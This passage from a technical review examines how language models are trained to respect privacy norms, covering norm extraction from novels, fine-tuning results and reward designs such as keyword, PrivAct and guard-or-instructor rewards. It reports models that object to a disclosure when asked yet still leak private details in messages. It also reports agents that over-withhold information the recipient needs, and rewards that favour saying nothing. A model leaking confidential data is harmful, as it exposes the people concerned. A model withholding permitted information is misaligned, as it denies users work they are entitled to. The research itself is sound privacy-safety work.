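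The instructions may have made the model too cautious about reporting flows. Franchi and colleagues told it repeatedly that many chunks would contain none and that it should not invent any. But they gave a similar warning about norms, and the model still found about five per chunk in every book, from a children's fantasy to a Russian novel about adultery. That steady rate may reflect the model's tendencies more than the novels' content. Without a hand count, nobody knows how many flows the model missed. Missed flows matter because a chunk wrongly marked as having no flow trains the next model to overlook disclosures.

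The model had extracted 11,554 norms before the third pass. It labelled 46.5% of them obligatory, 30.1% recommended and 15.1% prohibited. Franchi and colleagues attribute the small share of prohibitions to the way fiction shows expected behaviour more often than explicit bans. Wording probably contributes too, because "a confidant must keep a secret" counts as an obligation and "a confidant must not reveal a secret" as a prohibition, though both require the same thing. The differences between settings are more informative. Over 80% of the norms about worship and household management are obligatory, while norms of interpersonal ethics have the largest share of recommendations, at 38%. Governance accounts for 52% of the norms in *1984*, where the state regulates almost everything.

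Three of the novels were translated from French or Russian, and they supply 54% of all the norms. The researchers acknowledge that translation may have distorted some of these norms.

### The silhouette score

Franchi and colleagues also examined whether the norms fall into distinct groups. They used a second model to convert each norm into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then projected the embeddings onto two dimensions and measured how well the clusters separate. For a single norm, the silhouette score is

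s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other norms in its cluster and b is its average distance from the norms in the nearest other cluster. The score for the whole set is the average of s and can range from −1 to 1. Theirs is 0.77, which means that a typical norm is about four times as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own. Some clusters cover themes that many books share, such as interpersonal ethics, and others belong mainly to one book, such as the governance norms of *1984*.

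The score is evidence that the norms sort into recognisable topics. But methods that reduce embeddings to two dimensions often exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the separation may be weaker in the original space. The score also doesn't measure whether the extracted norms are accurate. An extractor that got every norm about surveillance backwards could score just as well, because opposite norms such as "citizens must report disloyal speech" and "citizens must not report disloyal speech" would probably land in the same cluster.

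### Errors in the extracted data

The extractor sometimes judged a fictional society by outside standards. In *1984*, the government's Records Department recalls books, rewrites them and reissues them without admitting to any change. The extractor marked this flow as inappropriate because it involves deception. But its instructions were to judge by the expectations of the depicted society, where the ruling Party requires such falsification. Franchi and colleagues point out the mistake and attribute it to general moral intuitions.

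The same model correctly judged that the telescreen's transmission of citizens' sound and pictures to the Thought Police was appropriate within that society. The difference may come from the prompt, which mentions that a totalitarian society may treat state surveillance as appropriate but gives no such hint about falsified records. If so, the model applied an example from the prompt but did not extend the principle to a new case.

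The mistake probably affects other flows from the novel. *1984* is the only one of the ten books with flows classed as interrogation, and the model judged 65% of these inappropriate. The researchers attribute this to coercion, but in the novel coercion is the authorities' normal way of obtaining a confession. Similar problems occur with real societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of models' answers with human data from an international survey.

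Irony causes a different kind of error. The norm about timing one's coughs comes from a scene in which Mr Bennet teases his wife, who has complained about their daughter Kitty's coughing. The norm passes all four tests for generality because it applies to a role, people cough often, the setting recurs and a stranger would understand it. It should have failed the test of whether the society recognises it, but to apply that test correctly the model has to detect that Mr Bennet is joking.

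Some extracted norms apply to the wrong people. In one record from *Pride and Prejudice*, the norm forbids a mother of unmarried daughters to introduce a wealthy bachelor whom she does not know personally. This is too narrow, because nobody in that society could properly introduce a stranger. The instruction to describe roles in detail may encourage this error. In a record from *1984*, the norm is too broad. It forbids any citizen under surveillance to disable the telescreen "at any time", but senior Party members may switch theirs off for a while. This exception only becomes clear when one of them does so, many chapters after the telescreen first appears, so a model that reads one chunk at a time can easily miss it.

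All these examples come from a small published sample, so they show what kinds of errors occur but not how common they are. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used people to check its norm data. Two of its authors agreed on answers to eight questions about the norms in each of 30 short stories. Two outsiders then answered the same questions for six stories each, and matched the authors' answers 100% and 98% of the time. Those stories were about simple norms such as not littering, so agreement on *Middlemarch* would surely be lower.

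Human checks can also remove a large share of the data. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) started with 120 human-written examples in which a robot needs a social norm to work out which object a person means, and kept 51 after a study with 210 participants. The filter suited that particular task, so the rate does not carry over to novels. Still, it removed more than half of a human-written set, and Franchi and colleagues trained on machine-written norms with no such filter.

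Checking norms from novels is harder because readers can reasonably disagree. *A City of Millions* (2025), which used language models to extract 70,509 social networks from fiction and nonfiction, reports a lack of good methods for evaluating such work. One reason is that the network may change with the narrator's perspective, as may the norms. As a practical compromise, several readers could write norms for a few hundred chunks, and the extractor's norms could be compared with theirs. The rubric in *NORMCRAFT* would suit this comparison because it penalises unsupported details and unjustified generalisations, which are the faults in the records about introductions and telescreens.

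### The extractor's memory of famous novels

All ten books are classics, and Qwen2.5-72B had very probably seen them during its original training. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books various models had memorised. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and counted the next 50 as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of producing them exactly. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B had memorised 38% of *Alice in Wonderland* but under 2% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. They also name *1984* among the popular books that the largest models had memorised heavily.

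Characters' names help models recognise a book. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) asked models for the title and author of short passages from 20 English novels. The models were right 63.8% of the time on average, but only 33.6% when the researchers hid the character's name. Franchi and colleagues left the characters' names in the chunks they gave the extractor, so it could usually recognise the novel while extracting norms.

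Franchi and colleagues suggest that this familiarity may improve the extraction. That is plausible, because the evidence for a norm is often spread over many chapters. If one chunk contains an elopement and the disgrace comes much later, a model that learned the plot in training can connect the two. But its training data may also include what critics and students have written about the book. The model could then attribute a norm to a passage that gives it little support, and the quotation in the record would make the norm look better supported than it is.

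Experiments on stories show how much models can depend on memory. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, replaced the characters' names in scripts and novels with names from another culture. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying who was speaking in television dialogue fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. Changing the names changed people's accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the passages still contained enough information to do the task. The drop was smaller when models inferred a character's personality from a novel, which is closer to extracting norms. GPT-4o fell from 56% to 52% and Meta's Llama 3.3 from 62% to 46%.

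Jiang and Ferraro also conclude that too much memory can impair reasoning, but their results support this only weakly. After the names were replaced, a prompt that discouraged recall raised a few scores by one or two points, but none returned to its level with the original names. This suggests that memory mostly helps models get the right answer, though it lets them do so without reasoning from the text.

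The extractor's memory of *1984* did not prevent the error about the Records Department, and may have contributed to it, since most writing about the book condemns the Party's lies. Replacing the names before extraction, as Jiang and Ferraro did, would show how many of the norms depend on recognising the book. The name-cloze test from *Speak, Memory* (2023), which asks a model to fill in the one missing name in a passage, could identify the chunks that the extractor has memorised best.

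Franchi and colleagues answer the concern about memorisation by noting that they test the trained models on material unlike the novels. A model is therefore unlikely to score well on the benchmarks by reciting the novels, but these tests do not show that the extracted norms are accurate. They also propose running the pipeline on organisational policies and community guidelines. The extractor will have seen few of these and little commentary on them, so it may do worse there than on *Pride and Prejudice*.

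## Supervised fine-tuning on extracted norms

Franchi and colleagues first fine-tuned seven models to read a passage from a novel and produce the same record that the extractor had produced for it. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, an eighth as many as the extractor.

### What the model sees and produces

The input is one chunk of a novel and a fixed instruction to consider which social contexts the passage contains, which norms about sharing information a reasonable person would expect there, and whether anything in the passage might violate them. The output is a structured record containing, in order, the model's reasoning, a yes-or-no field for whether any information is shared, and a list of information flows in the same format as the extractor's records.

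This stage therefore uses norms only as a short list attached to each flow. A passage about mourning dress in which nobody shares information counts as having no flows, even if the extractor found many norms in it. The reward later uses the full collection of norms.

The training instruction may also confuse the model about whose norms to apply. The extractor's instructions mention a fictional society, but the training instruction refers to "a reasonable person" instead. The model therefore learns to call the telescreen's reports to the Thought Police appropriate when asked about reasonable expectations. About 11% of the flows come from *1984*, enough for this to matter a little.

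The training set includes passages without flows because a model trained only on passages with flows would probably report flows that aren't there. But most chunks have no flow, and a model trained on all of them could do well by always answering "none". Franchi and colleagues therefore cut the passages without flows to the same number as those with flows. That leaves at most about 580 passages, which is a small training set.

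They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA computes

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. Only A and B change during training. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with r = 32 hold about 262,000 between them. *NORMCRAFT*, which fine-tunes the same Qwen3.5-9B with r = 32, trains 86.6 million numbers in all, or about 1% of the model's size. The run took 37 minutes on one graphics processor. LoRA makes training cheap, but it doesn't confine the effect to passages from novels. The addition is active on every prompt, so it can also change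 how the model judges a court case or writes an email.

### Why a model can learn the format alone

SFT minimises a loss that depends on how probable the model finds each token of the example answer:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the input and y_t is the token at position t. The loss weights every token equally. A record contains hundreds of tokens. Many are field names and stock phrases that recur in every example, and only a few express the judgement on a flow. So a model can remove most of the loss without getting better at the judgements.

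The judgements can be easy to predict for the wrong reasons. The extractor judged most flows appropriate, so a model gains something just by learning the most common answer. Each judgement also comes after the example's reasoning, which often already states the conclusion, so the model practises agreeing with a finished argument. The model later has to write the argument itself, but the training loss measures only how closely its argument resembles the examples, not whether it is right.

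Franchi and colleagues similarly describe SFT as teaching the structure of an answer. In their pilot runs, models scored close to the maximum on automatic checks of structure after SFT, which left little room for improvement on those checks. The benchmarks are a better test of judgement, because their cases look nothing like the novels.

### Results for the seven models

The table compares each model before SFT ("zero-shot", meaning without any examples) and after it. All figures are percentages, and the two HIPAA columns are macro F1 scores. Adjusted leakage is the share of helpful PrivacyLens answers that disclose something they should not. The last column is the leak rate when models write free responses to ConfAIde's scenarios. Google makes Gemma, Microsoft makes Phi and OpenAI makes GPT-OSS. OpenThinker3 is a later model in the same family as the one Hu and colleagues trained on legal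 cases.

| Model | HIPAA applies | Conduct complies | PrivacyLens questions | Adjusted leakage | Helpful answers | ConfAIde leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.3 → 93.4 | 72.4 → 73.3 | 95.1 → 97.6 | 27.1 → 27.4 | 97.2 → 97.8 | 95.2 → 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.1 → 69.6 | 73.1 → 72.3 | 90.5 → 95.3 | 31.9 → 29.2 | 96.5 → 95.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.2 → 79.3 | 58.6 → 44.8 | 98.4 → 99.5 | 26.8 → 25.8 | 69.6 → 60.5 | 67.4 → 35.9 |
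| Gemma-3-12B | 94.4 → 80.1 | 74.4 → 74.4 | 98.4 → 98.6 | 30.7 → 30.6 | 97.2 → 95.3 | 74.1 → 81.8 |
| Phi-4 | 96.3 → 90.1 | 67.0 → 62.0 | 96.9 → 97.0 | 23.1 → 22.0 | 99.4 → 99.6 | 91.5 → 88.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.6 → 63.9 | 73.4 → 58.2 | 88.4 → 85.9 | 12.1 → 17.6 | 98.8 → 93.3 | 98.9 → 97.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 77.6 → 83.0 | 15.8 → 15.8 | 85.9 → 96.2 | 27.1 → 26.5 | 44.2 → 75.9 | 81.1 → 21.1 |

The dash marks a result that is uncertain because the published row for Qwen3.5-4B after SFT is one value short.

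According to the study's abstract, SFT improves recognition of situations where privacy matters. On HIPAA cases, it did so for only two of the seven models. The other five got worse at recognizing when the law applies, with Qwen3.5-4B dropping 20.5 points. One possible reason is that Fan and colleagues drew the test's non-HIPAA cases from other disputes closely related to privacy. A model that became more alert to privacy in general could therefore start to judge that HIPAA applies to these cases, and lose points.

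Compliance judgements improved for one model, by 0.9 points, or about one extra correct answer. They got much worse for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-2B. Qwen3.5-2B scored 44.8, exactly what a model would score by answering "permitted" every time. Other patterns of answers could give the same score, but this is the simplest explanation, and it fits the training data, in which most flows are appropriate. If it is right, SFT made this model better at saying that HIPAA applied but left it unable to find any violations.

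OpenThinker3, by contrast, scored 15.8. A model that called everything prohibited would score 15.7, so OpenThinker3 may have been close to doing that both before and after SFT. Unreadable answers could also produce a low score, and they are the likelier explanation for GPT-OSS-20B's result on ConfAIde, where its ratings had exactly zero correlation with people's ratings before and after training.

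### Did the models become more cautious?

When models had to act, adjusted leakage fell in five of the seven, but in four of those by 1.1 points or less, and it rose by 5.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Franchi and colleagues call the shift towards withholding information "highly consistent", but the table supports a weaker claim. One point is about five of the 493 PrivacyLens cases. When the researchers checked 50 cases by hand, the LLM judge had misjudged at least one of the three answers compared in 40% of them, so differences of a point mean little.

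The evidence from ConfAIde is stronger. Leakage fell in five of the six models with clear figures, including drops of 60 points for OpenThinker3 and 31.5 for Qwen3.5-2B, but rose by 7.7 points for Gemma-3. The models, again except GPT-OSS-20B, also answered "no" more often to PrivacyLens questions about whether sharing would be acceptable. Because "no" is always the correct answer to those questions, the higher scores don't necessarily reflect better judgement.

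After SFT, the share of helpful answers fell in four models and rose in three, whereas general caution should have lowered it in all of them. In OpenThinker3, it rose from 44.2% to 75.9%. The model's adjusted leakage rate, which counts only helpful answers, hardly changed. But multiplying that rate by the share of helpful answers shows that helpful answers with a leak rose from about 12% of all cases to about 20%, because the model gave more helpful answers overall.

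Franchi and colleagues also cite VLM-GeoPrivacy, where accuracy fell after SFT, for example from 63.5% to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. A lower score alone does not show that a model became more cautious, since it can be wrong by naming a place too precisely or too vaguely.

The figures show fairly clearly that a model can object to a disclosure when questioned and still make it. After SFT, Qwen3.5-2B answered 99.5% of the PrivacyLens questions correctly but leaked in 25.8% of its helpful responses. Some published examples suggest that SFT occasionally taught the model to leave out private details without refusing to help. In one, about workplace support for a survivor of partner violence who had confided in a close friend, the untrained model passed on details of her situation, while the fine-tuned one gave general guidance without them. But when a lawyer was asked to comment on neighbourhood safety,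 both versions revealed a client's identity and presence at the scene of a crime. The judge marked all these answers as free of leaks, so the benchmark scores reflect neither the improvement nor the failure.

### Norms that require sharing

Even a real shift towards withholding information would be a poor sign that a model follows norms. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) defines privacy norms as requiring some flows of information as well as prohibiting others. The extractor's list of transmission principles includes "entitlement", where the recipient has a recognised right to the information, and "social obligation", where custom requires someone to pass it on. An assistant that keeps a patient's referral from the clinic breaks such a norm. The legal duty is often weaker, since most of the HIPAA clauses that Fan and colleagues used only permit disclosure. Even so, a model that judged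 every disclosure prohibited would be wrong in most of the court cases.

PrivacyLens cannot detect this mistake directly, because sharing is wrong in all of its cases. Shao and colleagues point out that John's job search could properly appear in an email to his manager if it had come up in a meeting that the manager attended. The benchmark doesn't include that version of the case, so a model that always omits the job search is penalized only if the judge finds its email unhelpful. *Say Something Else* (2026) describes the agent's task as working out how much information is enough for the purpose, so that the recipient gets what they need with little unnecessary disclosure.

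The same system can also both withhold too much and disclose too much. In the simulated conversations of *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, language models gave information to people who needed it and were entitled to it, but also to people who were not entitled to it. Making such a model generally more reluctant to disclose information would reduce the right disclosures as well as the wrong ones.

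*Capable but Careless* (2026) measured this loss of usefulness in agents that operate a computer for a user. One agent sent a contact all 12 items on a to-do list when four of them were inappropriate to share. The study tested a filter that removed private content from the agents' output without knowing what the task was. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2% on average, but the agents' usefulness fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter also deleted items the recipient needed. Hu and colleagues criticise safeguards of this type for matching sensitive patterns while ignoring context. *Capable but Careless* also tested having the agent list the recipient and the norms appropriate to that recipient before it wrote anything. This reduced leakage in every model tested without making the output worse, and it required no training.

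### Training a separate model to state the norm

*NORMCRAFT*, from November 2026, also has a model state the norms before the answer is written, but it uses a separate model for each step. A norm generator reads the situation and writes up to three norms that apply. A second model, the responder, receives the situation and those norms and writes the answer. Training changes only the generator. The norms are cultural, such as what clothing people expect in a particular country, and few concern privacy.

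The training set starts from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote scenarios in which a person has not yet acted, has followed the norm or has broken it. The set contains all three versions for 340 norms and only the violation for the other 270. The generator has to produce the same norm whatever the person did, so it can't succeed by describing the behaviour in the scene, which was the most common error in the extraction from novels.

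The main experiment uses Qwen3.5-9B as the generator and Qwen3.5-4B as the responder. An LLM judge scores the answers on two cultural-advice benchmarks, SafeWorld and CultureBank. Coverage is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching the reference norm. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference norm, averaged over answers. SOCIAL is a set of 2,315 multiple-choice questions from social studies.

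| Method | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness | SOCIAL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 | 94.0 |
| Responder after SFT | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 83.5 |
| With untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 94.6 |
| With untrained generator and three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 | 94.8 |
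| With trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 | 97.7 |

In the second row, the responder's accuracy on SOCIAL fell by more than ten points after fine-tuning on open-ended answers to the same scenarios. Most of the loss came from answers in the wrong form for a multiple-choice question. Imitation had taught the model a format, but the model had not necessarily forgotten anything about social norms. Leaving the responder unchanged avoids this loss.

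The advantage over SFT is large on SafeWorld, but training the generator accounts for little of it. Adding an untrained generator raised coverage by 20.3 points over the responder alone, and training it brought the rise to 24.4 points. The generator is also more than twice the responder's size, which put the fine-tuned responder at a disadvantage. For 291 of the 483 SafeWorld questions, the generator's instructions already state that the conduct described violates a norm. That hint makes naming the norm easier than it would be for an assistant that must first notice that a norm applies.

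Human scoring further weakens the case for the training. Two annotators, blind to which system wrote each answer, scored 50 SafeWorld scenarios. They put coverage at 73% with the trained generator and 75% with the untrained one given three examples, a difference well within the margin of error. They did confirm the generator's advantage in coverage over the fine-tuned responder, which scored 55%. On CultureBank the trained generator does better than the untrained one, but part of that gap may again come from formatting, since malformed generator output scores zero there.

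The strongest argument for the design is that one generator can serve many models. The same generator raised SafeWorld coverage by 13.5 to 36.4 points for all fourteen responders tested, and the smallest models generally gained most. With its help, a responder with 0.8 billion parameters matched the coverage of a 27-billion-parameter responder without it. The largest Qwen responder gained less, and its score on SOCIAL fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Because the norms are written out, a user could also read them and object.

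However, every answer requires a second model. To improve a four-billion-parameter responder, an operator has to run a nine-billion-parameter generator beside it and wait for both, and *NORMCRAFT* does not measure the delay. A wrong or overly broad norm passes straight into the answer because the generator gives no usable estimate of its confidence and has no procedure for norms that conflict. The responder also still decides what goes into the message, which is a problem for privacy because the PrivacyLens results show that models often make disclosures they object to.

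## Designing a reward for norm compliance

Reinforcement learning can make models less likely to make disclosures they object to, because the reward can score the message itself. The model then learns whatever the reward measures. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied research agents that read a company's private documents and search the web. An outsider who sees the searches may work out what the documents contain. Training an agent only to answer questions correctly made it leak more. When the researchers added a penalty from a classifier that detects leaks, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 34.0% before training to 6.5%, and accuracy still rose from 48.7% to 58.1%.

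A reward that only penalises leaks gives full marks to a model that says nothing. Most of the designs below therefore combine credit for useful information with a penalty for improper disclosure. They differ mainly in how far one can offset the other, and in who or what decides whether a disclosure was improper.

### Counting keywords

The keyword reward of Lan and colleagues has a simple formula:

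R = |A_present| / |A| − |D_present| / |D|

A is the set of required keywords, D is the set of restricted ones, and "present" marks the keywords that appear in the message. If an answer lacks the tags that separate the reasoning from the message, R is −1.

Suppose a clinic needs three items from a file that also holds two restricted ones. Each required item in the message adds 1/3 to the reward, and each restricted item subtracts 1/2. A message with exactly the three required items earns 1. Sending the whole file earns 0 (1 − 1), as does sending nothing.

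Dividing by the number of items makes the penalty for each leak smaller when the file holds more restricted items. With five restricted items, each leak would reduce the reward by only 0.2, which is less than the penalty for omitting a required item. Under contextual integrity, the presence of other secrets in the file doesn't make revealing a diagnosis less serious.

For each case, the researchers picked a medium (email or chat), one of ten areas of life such as finance or family, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, consent or proportionality. GPT-4 expanded these into a request and a file of personal details. The researchers told it to give the file's entries neutral names, such as "background" instead of "personal issues", so that the names would not reveal the answer. They also told it to choose keywords of one or two words that would be hard to avoid in a message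 that used the information.

Some of the keywords are poor choices. In one published case, the user asks the assistant to book a restaurant table "for my private event". One of the restricted items is a chat with a friend, for which GPT-4 chose the keyword "private". A discreet message that repeats the user's phrase therefore loses part of its reward.

The program also scores only the message, not the reasoning. The prompt tells the model to consider each item before writing and to call it necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. In another published case, the user wants to tell relatives about a friend's new job. Before training, the model's email mentioned that the friend had left the old job because of the long hours. After 2,400 training steps, the email left this out, although in its reasoning the model still called the detail "optional" and possibly helpful.

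The data consist of 590 training, 66 validation and 73 test examples. The model writes 16 answers to each training prompt. In the table, integrity is the percentage of test messages with no restricted keyword, utility is the percentage with every required keyword, and complete is the percentage that meet both.

| Model | Integrity | Utility | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5 → 59.4 | 35.9 → 43.7 | 4.7 → 26.6 |
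| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 → 57.8 | 53.1 → 51.6 | 12.5 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 → 75.0 | 62.5 → 67.2 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 → 78.1 | 67.2 → 64.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 → 79.7 | 64.3 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 → 89.1 | 67.3 → 82.8 | 24.5 → 73.4 |

All six models became more discreet, and none became much less useful. The Qwen scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they cover 64 of the 73 test cases. If so, each case is worth about 1.6 points, and the two drops in utility are of one case and two cases. The scores for the untrained Mistral and Llama models fit totals of 49 and 42 cases, perhaps because the researchers left out answers in the wrong format. Counting those answers as failures would increase these two models' gains.

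DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, did less well. Its integrity rose from 29.7% to 75.0%, but its utility fell from 73.4% to about 60%. Although the reward treats withholding and sharing equally, the model got better at withholding partly at the expense of sharing.

The results on PrivacyLens are stronger evidence, because its cases have much longer files and no keywords. Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 50.3% of them before training and 33.7% afterwards, while its average helpfulness rose from 1.99 to 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 3. Prompting the model to reason about each item, without training, lowered leakage to 44.8%, which is about a third of the total reduction. The rest came from training on short synthetic cases, so the model had learned something more general than avoiding particular words.

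Lan and colleagues also varied the weights on the two fractions. The first three columns below give the weights and the reward for sending the whole file. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Weight on required items | Weight on restricted items | Reward for the whole file | Complete | PrivacyLens leakage | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 48.4 | 38.5 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 59.4 | 35.7 | 2.02 |
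| 1 | 1 | 0 | 48.4 | 33.7 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 57.8 | 34.1 | 1.98 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 | 57.8 | 32.3 | 2.01 |

Sending nothing earns 0 in every row, so the weights determine which of the two lazy answers scores higher. The ratio of the weights matters much more than their size because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Doubling both weights would change only how they compare with the −1 for a format error.

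On PrivacyLens, leakage mostly fell as the relative weight on restricted items grew. The complete scores didn't follow the weights, since halving either weight raised the score by about ten points, even though the two changes shift the relative weight in opposite directions. Ten points is six or seven test cases, and training runs may well differ by that much by chance. Lan and colleagues conclude that the weights can shift the balance between integrity and utility. That looks right for extreme weights, but the test set is too small for a developer to fine-tune the balance this way.

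### Making privacy a precondition

Under the keyword reward, useful content can compensate for a leak. In the clinic example, a message with all three required items and one restricted item earns 0.5, while a message with a single required item and no leak earns only 0.33. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, designed a reward that rules out this exchange:

R = b₂ + (1 − b₂) · H^β, if L = 0

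R = −min(L^α + H^β + b₁, 1), if L > 0

L is the share of the sensitive items that an LLM judge finds in the answer. H is helpfulness, which a judge rates as poor (0), unsatisfactory (1/3), good (2/3) or excellent (1). The exponents are α = 0.5 and β = 2, and b₁ and b₂ are constants set before training.

Helpfulness raises the reward only if nothing leaks. The square root penalizes small leaks heavily. Revealing one of four items gives L^0.5 = 0.5, half the value for revealing all four. Once there is a leak, helpfulness adds to the penalty. With b₁ = 0, a useless answer that reveals one of two items gets −0.71, and an excellent answer with the same leak gets −1. This is an odd way to rank the two answers, because the second is at least helpful, but Cheng and colleagues intend it to remove any incentive to accept a small leak for a more helpful answer.

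Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The system has three agents: a generator that drafts a message, a verifier that criticises the draft, and a refiner that writes the final version. Each agent writes four versions for each input it receives, so one case produces 64 final messages. A final message counts as preferred if its reward is at least 0.5 and as rejected otherwise. Each critique gets the average reward of the final messages that follow from it.

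With this threshold, the size of the penalty for a leak doesn't affect the refiner, because every leaking message has a negative reward and is rejected anyway. It affects only the verifier, through the averages. For messages without a leak, b₂ determines how helpful they have to be to pass. When b₂ is 0, a "good" message gets a reward of (2/3)² = 0.44 and fails, so only an "excellent" one passes. When b₂ is 0.45, even an "unsatisfactory" message passes, with a reward of 0.45 + 0.55 · (1/3)² = 0.51.

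The results for Llama-3.1-8B follow these steps. Leakage is the percentage of final messages that reveal anything sensitive, across ten attempts at each test case.

| b₂ | Lowest rating that passes | Leakage | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 9.7 | 0.710 |
| 0 | Excellent | 12.1 | 0.822 |
| 0.3 | Good | 9.6 | 0.775 |
| 0.45 | Unsatisfactory | 6.3 | 0.737 |
| 0.5 | Poor | 4.5 | 0.638 |

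For the refiner, b₂ works more like a switch with four positions than the control knob that Cheng and colleagues describe for balancing privacy and helpfulness. Another of their experiments fits this reading. With b₂ at 0.45, they raised β from 2 to 3, which lowers the reward of an "unsatisfactory" message to 0.47, just below the threshold. Leakage rose from 6.3% to 12.3% and helpfulness from 0.737 to 0.788. Both are close to the results for lower values of b₂.

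The researchers trained on 394 PrivacyLens cases and tested on the other 99. With Mistral-7B and b₂ = 0.3, leakage fell from 20.0% to 11.4% and helpfulness rose from 0.838 to 0.863. Their headline reduction of 12.32 points is relative to a rival multi-agent system that leaked in 23.7% of its messages, more than the untrained model did.

The choice of judge affects these results considerably. The judge in the main tests was Mistral-7B, which was also the model the researchers fine-tuned in this experiment. When GPT-4o judged the same outputs, leakage still fell after training, from 28.8% to 21.0%, but helpfulness dropped from 0.708 to 0.472. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own, which is why Lan and colleagues, whose judge was GPT-4o, left OpenAI's models out of their tests. The results for Llama held up better under GPT-4o. With b₂ = 0.45, it also found less leakage after training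 (9.9%, down from 13.5%) and slightly more helpfulness.

A strict rule also makes false alarms harmful, because one wrongly flagged leak changes the reward for an excellent message from 1 to −1. In an earlier check against human labels, the Mistral judge correctly classified 92% of 153 possible leaks. The remaining errors would do the most harm if they were systematic, for example if the judge treated every address as secret, as one apparently did in the address confidentiality case.

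### Training a guard or an adviser

Both of these rewards train the model that writes the message. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small second model to supervise it, leaving the first unchanged. In their example, Emily has given her assistant a meeting time and her ID number. Her subordinate Mike asks for both, though he is entitled only to the meeting time.

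They compare two kinds of supervisor, each a four-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. A guard reads the outgoing message and either allows or blocks it. Its reward is 1 for the correct decision and 0 for the wrong one. An instructor gives advice before the assistant writes, such as "Decline the request for credit score". Its reward depends on what the assistant then discloses:

AD = 2 · n_s / (n_s + n_u + N_s)

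AD stands for appropriate disclosure. N_s is the number of items the assistant may share, n_s is how many of those it shares, and n_u is how many forbidden items it shares.

The next table applies the message-level rewards to the clinic example, which has three items to share and two to withhold. For the reward from Cheng and colleagues, we set b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0.3. We also assume that the judge rates a message with every needed item as excellent, one with a single needed item as unsatisfactory, and silence as poor.

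| Message to the clinic | Lan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything needed, nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything needed and one restricted item | 0.50 | −1 | 0.86 |
| One needed item, nothing else | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| No information at all | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The whole file | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |

All three rewards rank the same message highest but differ on nearly everything else. The appropriate disclosure reward penalizes leaks the least. It gives 0.75 for sending the whole file, more than for a cautious message with one useful item.

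That leniency may have contributed to a training failure. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the instructor for appropriate disclosure from the start, the assistant withheld only 45.0% of forbidden items in new scenarios, down from 70.0% before training. They attribute this drop to a noisy signal early in training. Noise must be part of the explanation, because the score for appropriate disclosure, which was being rewarded, also fell from 77.1% to 72.3%.

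Rewarding the assistant only for withholding forbidden items caused the opposite problem. It withheld 97.4% of them but shared just 48.0% of what it should have, less than with no supervisor. Using the two rewards in turn, with 400 steps on withholding and then 200 on appropriate disclosure, solved this. The assistant then withheld 94.2% of forbidden items and shared 80.6% of permitted ones.

The trained guard also prevented many leaks, with 83.6% of forbidden items withheld, but the share of permitted items that reached the recipient fell from 79.3% to 69.0%. This is because the guard is rewarded for blocking correctly, which cannot teach the system what to send instead. If a message contains both the meeting time and the ID number, blocking it is correct and earns a reward of 1, even though Mike then doesn't learn when the meeting is. The assistant receives only an error message, and Wen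 and colleagues found that it often kept resending until it gave up.

The instructor's advantage over simpler methods is smaller than it appears from these figures. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the assistant's standing instructions based on the assistant's failures, without training any weights. This method scored 83.8% on appropriate disclosure, compared with 86.5% for the instructor. But the instructor did much better against new attacks designed to extract information, withholding 79.5% of forbidden items, compared with 55.1% for the rewritten instructions.

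### A reward tied to stated norms

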